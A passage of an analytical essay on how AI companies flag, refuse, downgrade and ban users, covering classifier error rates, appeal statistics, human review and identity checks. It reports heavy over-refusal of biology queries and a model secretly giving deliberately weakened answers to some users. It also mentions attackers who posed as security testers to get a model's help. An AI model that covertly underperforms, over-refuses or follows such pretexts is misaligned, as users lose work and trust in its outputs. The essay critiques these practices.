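An average also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first system, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from a fairly easy exam set and 26.05% on graduate-level ones. Most users will never notice such a classifier, but it might block a working chemist every day. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes in the paper's tests, so the problem may shrink.

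Wrong flags were still a problem in the summer of 2026. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, its safeguards blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted those blocks as failures, Fable 5's overall score barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards had apparently blocked more than a third of those questions.

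Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to accept these false positives and frustrate biologists for a while because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Any company that sets a threshold faces a similar choice, because moving the threshold reduces either false positives or false negatives and increases the other, though a better classifier can reduce both.

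Language models also refuse requests on their own, without a separate classifier. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave several models 100 protein sequences standing in for toxins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin set and 37 of the harmless set, so 61% of its refusals were right. If only 1% of the sequences had stood in for toxins, instead of half, the same refusal rates would have made about 1.5% of its refusals right.

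These are all rates for blocked or refused requests. A false-positive rate for bans would be much more useful for deciding whether software should impose them, but no AI company seems to publish one.

### Messages, sessions and people

A per-message false-positive rate understates the share of innocent users who will be flagged, because each user sends many messages. If each harmless message has a probability *f* of triggering a false flag, and the flags are independent, the chance that an innocent user gets at least one over *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is 0.05%, that chance is about 5% over 100 messages and 39% over 1,000. A company that banned users after a single flag would eventually ban a large share of its most active innocent users.

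The obvious remedy is to wait for several flags, and Anthropic lists "repeated violations" among its reasons for bans. If false flags were independent, this would work quite well, since only about 1.4% of innocent users would receive three or more over 1,000 messages.

But false flags aren't independent. The chemistry results suggest that they cluster on people who work with certain subjects. Mara will write about the sacked engineer for months, and a classifier that misreads one scene will probably misread the next. Fewer innocent users are flagged than the formula predicts, but those users are flagged repeatedly. Three violations on her record may therefore look damning but be little stronger evidence against her than one.

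Some companies instead report rates per session. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct triggers, so it isn't an error rate. Heloir Yan also points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a session can be one question or an agent working for hours through hundreds of steps. A programmer who runs long jobs could trigger the safeguards in far more than 5% of sessions.

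A company that bans users automatically should publish the share of innocent users it bans over a fixed period, such as a year. Ideally, it would also break this down by type of use, so that novelists and chemists could see their risk of a wrongful ban.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the numbers of accounts it bans, appeals it receives and bans it overturns. In the table, the figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic (2025), those for 2025 from later updates by Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026), and the newest from Anthropic (2026), updated in July. The percentages are based on its rounded totals.

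| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

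This table does not give an error rate. A defender of Anthropic would not be justified in saying that it gets fewer than four bans in 1,000 wrong. Nor was 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, justified in taking the failure of roughly nine appeals in ten as proof that Anthropic would rather punish ten thousand innocent people than let one guilty person go.

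Anthropic received only three to five appeals for every 100 bans. The optimistic estimate of the error rate assumes that everyone wrongly banned will appeal and win, but some innocent people never see the notice, don't expect an answer or move to another chatbot. The reviewer may also repeat the original mistake.

Many people who lose their appeals are presumably guilty, not innocent as the pessimistic reading assumes, because appealing takes a spammer almost no effort. A reviewer who rejects 90% of appeals might be careless, or might be doing an excellent job on appeals that mostly have no merit.

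The 2026 figures are consistent with very different error rates. Suppose 1% of the 11.4 million bans, or 114,000, were wrong. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and about three-quarters of them won, Anthropic would have reversed 42,000 bans. It would have reversed the same number if 10% of the bans, or 1.14 million, were wrong, a tenth of the wrongly banned users appealed, and a little over a third of them won.

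The true error rate could be lower than even 0.37%. Some successful appeals may have come from people who did break the rules but were given a second chance or lied convincingly. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from the previous half-year.

In the 2026 jump, bans rose almost eightfold in six months and reversals rose about 25-fold. Perhaps the software got worse, reviewers got more generous, or Anthropic banned huge numbers of bulk accounts along with some real customers. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason. The description of what leads to enforcement has also changed. The two 2025 updates mentioned only the usage policy, while the 2026 updates add the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, so the rows may not cover quite the same thing.

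Anthropic evidently has better data than this. It says on its help pages that it charges users for some blocked requests in the three categories where "our false positive rates are lowest". To make that comparison, the company must have some estimate of the rate for each category.

Still, Anthropic discloses more about bans than OpenAI, which doesn't seem to publish comparable worldwide totals for bans, appeals and reversals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) collects case studies of romance scams, covert influence campaigns and similar operations. They show what misuse looks like, but they can't show how often OpenAI is wrong, because the company chooses the cases and is unlikely to include users it banned by mistake.

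## Does putting a human reviewer in the process correct the errors?

In the example of a chatbot with 100 million users, the reviewer wrongly confirmed 5% of the false flags, but that figure was invented. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20%, about 20,000 innocent people would remain flagged alongside the 810 real planners, and precision after review would fall from 14% to about 4%. Michigan's investigators may have done even worse, since the state later reversed 44% of the fraud findings it had referred to them.

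A common explanation for why reviewers miss errors is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. A reviewer might confirm a ban because the software recommended it, or fail to act on a violation because the software didn't flag it. Reviewers who see only flagged messages can't catch the violations the software missed.

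### Reviewers who let mistakes stand

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. The 5 was always wrong, since each teacher saw work that deserved either 8 or 2. The teachers also saw a list showing which answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

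When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. The researchers estimated the difference at 22% using a regression. The raw averages, 1.59 points away for the AI and 1.39 for the colleague, differ by about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. This is worrying for Mara because a false flag, like a harsh mark, is a mistake against the person being judged. The teachers had little at stake, but their task was also much easier than deciding whether she means what she writes.

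People also accept more mistakes when correcting them takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a figure let more errors through. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A company could create the same problem by letting reviewers confirm a ban with one click but requiring a written explanation to reject one.

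Professionals can miss a system's faults too. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found them as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), but human oversight did not.

Reviewers can also trust software too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people judge whether statements were true after seeing a probability estimate from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and following the AI every time would have scored 73.3%. They did better than the AI when its confidence was low. When its confidence was above about two-thirds, they would have done better to follow it, but they trusted their own judgement too much. In a second experiment, people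 who saw the AI's estimate and decided every case were right 72.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when software decided the cases where the AI's confidence was high and people decided the rest.

Overall accuracy is a poor goal when violations are rare, so this argument for automating confident decisions is weaker than it looks. In the earlier example, more than 99% of the violence flags were false. Software optimized only for overall accuracy would dismiss them all and miss every user who was planning violence.

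### Reviewers who helped

The best evidence for human judgement comes from child protection in a US county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child going into foster care, and were free to ignore it. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall.

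The trial directly shows that the algorithm helped the people. It is weaker evidence that the people improved on the algorithm, because using the score alone was legally and practically impossible, so the trial couldn't test it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated that the teams probably did better than the score alone would have. The score used past records, but the teams also knew what the caller had just alleged. The gains were concentrated in the more complex cases.

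*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a trial of risk scores in bail hearings. The scores didn't make the judge more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made the decisions worse. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court cases with an AI assistant caught most of the assistant's mistakes but relied on others.

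So human review sometimes works, and a company can't assume that its own reviewers resemble the social workers more than the Greek teachers.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. He argues that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, when most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably. He also argues that such policies can do harm by letting an agency adopt a bad system on the grounds that a person will check it, and then blame that person when it fails.

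Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, yet he blamed the arrest on a poor investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green puts more of the blame on the people who chose to use the system.

An AI company whose violence classifier has a precision below 1% could likewise reassure the public that people review every flag, then blame mistakes on a reviewer who had 30 seconds per flag. Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. Public approval suits a government better than a private company, but a company could still publish tests of its reviewers.

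Green's evidence may be too pessimistic about experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the task, while experts doing their usual work showed much weaker bias or none. Green himself cites *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which staff at a Pennsylvania child welfare hotline overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But expertise isn't enough, since the Greek teachers were also doing a familiar task.

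*Better together* argues that human oversight also serves accountability and empathy. Someone accused of planning violence may reasonably want a person to hear them out and take responsibility for the decision. An anonymous reviewer who never speaks to Mara gives her little of that.

Johann Laux accepts that reviewers are fallible and wants institutions designed to allow for their mistakes. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes his proposals, which include rotating reviewers, making decisions collectively and publishing tests of how well oversight works. Like Laux, Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions. Green is right that human review shouldn't count as a safeguard until someone has tested it.

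### What makes a review more than a formality

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the software without fearing for their jobs. The social workers in the child protection trial had full discretion. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A company should therefore check how often reviewers overrule the software. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. We can't tell from that percentage alone whether the system was very good or the officers had stopped questioning it.

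Reviewers also need enough time. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. That saves time when the AI is right, but it also means people give its confident mistakes the least scrutiny. This evidence doesn't show how many minutes each case needs, so a company would have to test its reviewers at different speeds.

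A reviewer may benefit more from the full context than from another opinion from software. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. For Mara's reviewer, the useful context is the older conversation about the novel.

Training helps somewhat. The European Union paper cites research in which showing people a system's failures during training reduced automation bias, while Green cites older work showing that training can't eliminate it. In airport security, software inserts fake threats into X-ray images and tells screeners whether they caught them. An AI company could likewise put harmless thriller chapters and realistic threats into its review queue, which would keep reviewers alert and measure how often they are wrong.

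Finally, reviewers should record their own judgement before seeing the software's score. Green cites experiments in which a similar step improved joint decisions. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases left to people reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. That experiment didn't test recording a judgement first, but its result suggests that Mara's reviewer would probably lose little by reading her messages before seeing "violence: 97%". For the most serious sanctions, two people could judge the case separately.

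### What human review costs

Even a good review process misses some real threats. *Power Echoes* (2026) notes that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and that moderators may focus too much on some kinds of content and become less sensitive to others. If nearly every violence flag is false, a tired reviewer could start dismissing the flags out of habit. Careful discussion doesn't guarantee the right decision either. OpenAI staff reviewed the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada and decided not to alert the police.

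Review also takes time, and the person waiting may be a banned user or someone in danger. If each of Anthropic's roughly 63,000 daily bans took five minutes to review, the company would need 750 people reading for seven hours every day. Many of those bans probably involve bulk accounts that need less careful review, so the number of reviewers could be much smaller.

The number of reviewers needed also varies by language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated human review of hateful tweets, with software choosing which ones people saw first. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce users' exposure to hate in German, while a similar reduction in Arabic would take at least ten times as many. A company that assigned the same number of reviewers to every language would protect users much less well in some of them.

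Human review also intrudes on users' privacy. To check every violence flag in the earlier example, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people. Giving reviewers more context makes this intrusion worse. A company can reduce it by showing them the flagged exchange first and opening older conversations only when the decision depends on them.

Reviewing can also harm the reviewers. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) notes that exposure to extremely toxic content is known to cause mental health problems. Improving the classifier would protect staff as well as users, because better filtering would spare reviewers some of that material.

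### Language models as second reviewers

A language model can read an account's history in seconds, without a stranger seeing it or its content harming a moderator. The main doubt is whether the model would judge the case well. *HateBuffer* (2025) concluded that language models still lacked the accuracy and consistency needed for moderation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that they may give inconsistent final verdicts but are very good at identifying problematic passages, which they can match to the relevant rules for a human reviewer.

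Models have improved quickly, so the doubts about their verdicts may already be out of date. In the fact-checking study, the researchers estimated that if GPT-4o were replaced with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. That result may not apply to judging what Mara intended.

Even an accurate second model may repeat the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when language models are wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. The correlation was stronger among models that were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude, so another Claude model might make the same mistake about Mara's chapter. If a second model repeated half of the 100,000 false flags in the earlier example,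 50,000 innocent people would still be flagged, ten times as many as with the imagined human reviewer.

A human reviewer isn't fully independent of the automated review. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that a platform's second review shares its policy, training and tools with the first. If the written policy treats every detailed description of an attack as a threat, a model and a person could both apply it correctly and still ban a novelist for describing an attack in a story.

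*The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tested language models that approved or denied requests using written criteria and verified facts. The models could favour an unverified claim when the customer sent it in a separate follow-up message. An appeal is also a follow-up message, sent after a decision, and it often contains a claim the company can't verify. A model reviewing appeals might therefore restore Mara's account simply because she wrote back, and do the same for someone who lied.

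A second model would be more useful if it came from another developer and read the surrounding conversations without access to the first model's score. It could search Mara's account for innocent explanations and show a human reviewer only the exchange about the novel. The company should test it on the same planted cases as its human reviewers, including some that the first model misclassified.

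## Can warnings, downgrades, suspensions and bans be automatic?

Refusals, warnings, ended chats and switches to a weaker model are the easiest sanctions to leave to software.

### Limits within a conversation

Suppose software refuses to answer Mara's message about the front desk. She loses one reply, and a minute later she can ask again and explain that the question is for a novel. Human review would hardly help her, because a ten-minute wait would bother her more than the refusal, and a stranger would have read her draft. Checking the reply afterwards wouldn't work in the dangerous cases, because the company can't take back instructions for a weapon once someone has read them.

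Most flags for rare dangers will still be wrong, but that is tolerable here because each mistake usually costs so little.

Switching to a weaker model can have little effect on results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards did this in 20.9% of attempts at one set of coding tasks. Fable 5 still scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards. The difference was small because the weaker model was nearly as good at these tasks.

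Some users, such as professional biologists, lose far more. Fable 5 blocks so many biology research requests that Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional work in the field, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Reviewing each block by hand wouldn't make the model usable for a biologist. A better remedy is to vet the person once, and Anthropic has a programme that gives life scientists access to models with looser safeguards.

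The same help page explains that Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including biology ones, to disrupt coordinated attacks. These charges amount to small automatic fines. They are reasonable, since a gang could otherwise test thousands of wordings for free, but innocent biologists pay them too. Anthropic could waive the charge for each user's first few blocks every month, and a gang would still face a large bill.

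Ending a chat is slightly harsher than refusing a request, because the user can't continue the conversation. According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026), Anthropic has let some Claude models end chats since August 2025, as a last resort after refusals and attempts to change the subject. Anthropic hadn't published how often this happens.

Since November 2026 Anthropic has also had a rule against "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. The rule exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that ending the chat is the main penalty and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans. That penalty suits the rule, because software could easily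 mistake a chapter of insults from Mara's villain for needless cruelty, and she would lose only a chat.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to disagree about when ending a chat is safe. Claude isn't supposed to end a chat if the user seems likely to harm themselves or someone else. OpenAI's newer feature ends chats in which a user seems to be dwelling on seriously hurting someone. Continuing the chat makes sense if the chatbot might calm the person down, and ending it makes sense if more conversation would help them plan or feed an obsession. The right choice probably varies from person to person, and the software has to make it in seconds. A company that ends such chats should at least leave a crisis line number on the screen.

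### A downgrade users couldn't see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it restricted help with building the most advanced language models. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. For biology and cybersecurity, Fable 5 openly passed the request to a weaker model. For this kind of AI development, it gave deliberately weakened answers itself, without telling the user.

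*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description, which Anthropic has since replaced. The methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it wrote, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Those percentages are small, but the organisations affected could have received weakened answers to a large share of their requests. If all the weakened answers went to 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, 30% of their requests would be affected (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably use Claude far more than average, so the real share was likely lower, but they could still have received weakened answers regularly without finding out.

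Within hours of the launch, researchers objected to a paragraph in the 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, calling it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

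Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one until they find a way around it, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and launch it quickly with "very few false positives", as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). This is a serious argument, because Anthropic warned after the change that users might see more false positives, so secrecy may have spared some innocent people a block.

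But the innocent people it did affect were much worse off. Suppose an engineer at a small company asks Fable 5 why her training run keeps failing. If it refuses, she loses a minute and can then ask a colleague or another chatbot. A deliberately poor answer could waste a week of her time and thousands of dollars in computing, and she might abandon a good idea. Refusals are easy to defend because people can work around them, which she can't do if she doesn't know her answer was restricted.

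Secrecy also hides the company's mistakes, because users can't report false positives they can't see. Anthropic would have had to rely on its own tests to know whether there were few of them. Users the safeguard never affected also have a reason to distrust their answers. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers were poor for ordinary reasons and another 0.03% were made poor deliberately. Only about one poor answer in 170 would be deliberate, but anyone who got a poor answer could wonder whether theirs was.

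A one-hour suspension with a clear notice can be easier to defend than a hidden downgrade, even though it restricts the user more. The suspended user knows what happened and can complain or use something else in the meantime.

Anthropic's handling of biology also weakens the case for secrecy. It made that restriction visible from the start, although a biological weapon is much more dangerous than a competitor's training run. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in holding competitors back, so users had more reason to want to see what it was doing. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction and that its serious mistake was hiding it. That seems right, though some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could still use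 its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic now tells users when it sends flagged requests for AI development to a weaker model, and gives developers who connect their own software to Claude a reason for the refusal. In Anthropic's apps, a notice explains the switch and a label shows which model answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the chat. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic promises similar notices for two of its other models.

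Even with the notice, users may struggle to find what triggered a block, because the safeguards check everything the model reads, including files and search results, and the text at fault may not be their own. Notices can also get lost when people use Claude through another company's product. According to a reply in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, the editor still labelled answers as Fable 5 after the switch to another model, and users could see the switch only in their usage or billing breakdown. Anthropic could require companies that resell its models to pass the notice on.

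### Holding an account while someone checks

Some suspensions are fixed penalties that end automatically, like OpenAI's 24-hour pause. Others are provisional holds, which last until the company decides what to do with the account. Software can impose either kind immediately, but a provisional hold is only fair if someone actually makes that decision.

The case for acting immediately is strongest during an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Claude carried out most of the operation, often making several requests a second. If a company left such an account open overnight until a reviewer was available, the attackers could keep using its model in the meantime.

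Attackers can also open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did after a ban. A hold on one account may achieve little unless the company also finds the others. But it has to link accounts carefully, because two accounts with the same card and home address may belong to a married couple.

In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged accounts, 100 of them flagged wrongly, a hold stops the 900 real violators as quickly as an immediate ban, but fewer innocent people lose their accounts. If software freezes all 1,000 accounts and staff review them within a day, catching 60% of the mistakes, 60 innocent people lose access for up to a day and 40 lose their accounts. If software instead bans all 1,000 and staff review only the appeals, far fewer mistakes are corrected. If ten of the innocent people appeal, six get their accounts back at the same 60% rate, and 94 don't.

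The comparison depends on the review taking a day. A hold should therefore come with a deadline, after which the account reopens unless a named employee has extended the hold and recorded why. Otherwise, a backlog would keep Mara waiting without hurting the company. A deadline could let attackers back in whenever reviewers fell behind. The company could reduce that risk by reopening accounts with some functions disabled, such as Claude's ability to run code, and by reviewing the most dangerous cases first.

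A hold can also let people keep access to their existing work. Mara could lose the ability to send messages but still read and download her chapters. The company would lose almost nothing and a phishing gang would gain very little, because the hold would still stop new requests as effectively as a full lockout.

### Identity checks

A company can also ask a flagged user to prove who they are before it decides whether to ban them. Anthropic began using the verification firm Persona for this in April 2026. Users photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The process usually takes less than five minutes, and they get several attempts.

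Anthropic said in April that the checks applied to a few cases of "potentially fraudulent or abusive behaviour", according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). After a privacy policy update caused alarm in June, the Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar said on X that the update covered a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal the flag, the Miami Herald reported.

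Anthropic's help page describes the prompt more broadly, as something users may see during "routine platform integrity checks". Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, which compares two versions of the page, shows that the company kept that phrase in June and didn't add Shihipar's narrower description. A company should explain on its help page why it wants a user's passport, so that users don't have to find the reason in an engineer's post on X.

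An identity check, used as Shihipar described, is a good middle step because it lets people clear themselves before they lose anything. It works best when the dispute is about identity or age. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts automatically. An adult could prove their age with a driving licence in minutes. An identity check wouldn't resolve Mara's case, because it can't show whether she was writing a novel.

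The check itself is also a burden. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example when it reviews an appeal. Gizmodo reported that the messaging service Discord dropped plans to use Persona after researchers found that Persona had been checking people's biometric data against government watchlists. Someone who doesn't want to send Persona a face scan, or who has only digital identification, needs another way to respond to the flag.

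In October 2026 several people said Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was a paying customer who said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand but not in Russia, and its published policy on supported countries doesn't mention citizenship.

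If Anthropic did ban people because of their passports, it made the same kind of mistake as Michigan by treating a weak proxy as proof. A passport shows nationality, but many people live outside the country that issued theirs. A residence permit or a local phone bill would be much better evidence of where someone lives.

The evidence for this explanation is limited, because it comes from the users themselves and Anthropic hadn't commented. Some people with Chinese passports also reportedly passed the check, even though Claude isn't available in China. One user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic said its systems had detected "a large number of signals" and its team had confirmed them. Anthropic may have had other evidence, but it didn't identify the signals in the letter, so an innocent person would have had nothing specific to respond to.

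### Bans for facts and bans for intentions

A company that bans millions of accounts in six months, as Anthropic did, can automate many of those bans, but only for some kinds of violation.

| Suspected violation | Useful evidence | Innocent explanation | What software can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk fake accounts | Hundreds of sign-ups with the same device and pattern of use | A school is registering its students | Ban, with an easy way back |
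| Use from an unsupported region | Repeated connections and a billing address there | The user is travelling or has a foreign passport | Block access there; ask before a ban |
| Payment fraud | The bank confirms that the card was stolen | A parent didn't recognise a family member's purchase | Freeze the account until the bank answers |
| Cyber abuse | Requests for working attack code | A client hired the user to test its security | Block replies and freeze the account |
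| Planning violence | Messages about a target or a weapon | The user is writing fiction or is afraid of someone else | Block replies and freeze the account |

Even the first three rows can involve some guesswork. A platform can see that someone connected from an unsupported country, but it has to infer that they live there. A ban for payment fraud is easy to justify once a bank has confirmed the theft, and much harder when a customer has only disputed a charge.

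In the last two rows, more data of the same kind may not resolve the uncertainty. Someone who uploads thousands of stolen passwords and asks which ones belong to a bank's customers could be a thief or a member of the bank's security team. Harmful and beneficial requests can also look alike in biology. Anthropic illustrates this with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom.

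Security professionals are therefore especially exposed to wrongful bans, because their job involves doing what attackers do, but with the owner's permission. Claiming to have that permission can't be enough, because the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Automatically accepting every such claim would help spies, but rejecting them all would lead to bans for the people who protect hospitals from them.

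A real tester can usually produce a contract that names the systems they may attack, and a reviewer can call the client. Anthropic also lets people who do defensive security work apply in advance to its Cyber Verification Program, so that much of this checking happens when no enforcement decision is pending.

When a ban depends on what the user meant, software should therefore block replies and freeze the account, and a person should decide on the ban after hearing from the user. If the user doesn't respond, the reviewer can still decide on the evidence, but shouldn't treat silence as a confession the way Michigan did.

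### Meta's mistaken bans in 2025

Social media companies have automated account bans for longer than AI companies have, and Meta's bans in 2025 show how badly this can go. In July, the BBC reported that Instagram had permanently banned three people after accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, restored their accounts after the BBC asked its press office about them. One of the three, a man from Aberdeen, had also lost his linked Facebook account, and said he had lost sleep and felt isolated because of the accusation.

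More than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, and over 27,000 had signed a petition about the problem. Meta acknowledged a technical error that had affected Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts.

Like Anthropic's appeal counts, these numbers can't show how often the company was wrong. The three restored accounts are stronger evidence of mistakes, because Meta reversed its own decisions. They also suggest that Meta could have found the mistakes earlier, since who was asking had changed but the accounts had not.

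The stated reason for a ban can hurt a user more than losing access. A user might forget an unexplained ban from a photo-sharing service within a month, but not an accusation of child exploitation. An AI company should treat the accusation as part of the penalty and have a person check it before sending it, even when software has already frozen the account.

### What a ban costs

A company should estimate the cost of a wrongful ban from what the particular user stands to lose:

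- conversations, files and instructions built up over months, which may be much less useful after export
- money already paid, such as a subscription or prepaid credit
- other accounts, if the company links them to the banned one
- income, when the user has a deadline or has built a product that depends on the model
- the chance to return, if the company blocks new accounts as well

The company can cheaply reduce some of these losses. The man in New Zealand said Anthropic had charged him for a subscription two days before the ban. Refunds for unused time and credit should be automatic unless the payment itself was fraudulent. A right to export data also helps. Another user in Meduza's report could still download his chats after his ban, though his appeal failed.

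Lost income is harder to repair. If a freelance programmer misses a deadline because of a ban, restoring the account won't bring the client back. If a small company has built its customer service on Claude, a ban can cut off hundreds of its customers, who have never heard of Anthropic's rules. A person should contact a business like that before cutting off its access, unless an attack is under way.

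Organisations face a greater risk than individual users when one member's flag can block everyone. Suppose software wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent users each year, and a single flag blocks the whole organisation. If the flags are independent, a firm with 200 employees has a 63% chance of wrongly losing access at least once in a year (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), while a freelancer subject to the same error rate has a 0.5% chance.

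Large companies can at least object publicly. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. OpenAI replied publicly that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. A firm with ten employees is unlikely to get that kind of attention, and it has no leading AI model of its own to fall back on.

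By default, the platform should therefore freeze only the flagged member and let their colleagues keep working. Freezing everyone makes sense if the organisation itself appears to be fake, or if an attacker has taken over its administrator's account and could create new members.

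## Can reports of child sexual abuse material be automatic?

A company can choose whether to ban a user, but US law requires it to report child sexual abuse material it knows about. The report goes to NCMEC, the nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, and then to the police. An automatic report can therefore lead to a criminal investigation before anyone has looked at the file.

### What US law requires

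Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a company to report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that suggest an apparent offence. The offences are those involving child pornography (the statute's term) and, since the *REPORT Act* (2024), child sex trafficking and enticement. If an offence only seems to be planned or imminent, the company may report it but doesn't have to.

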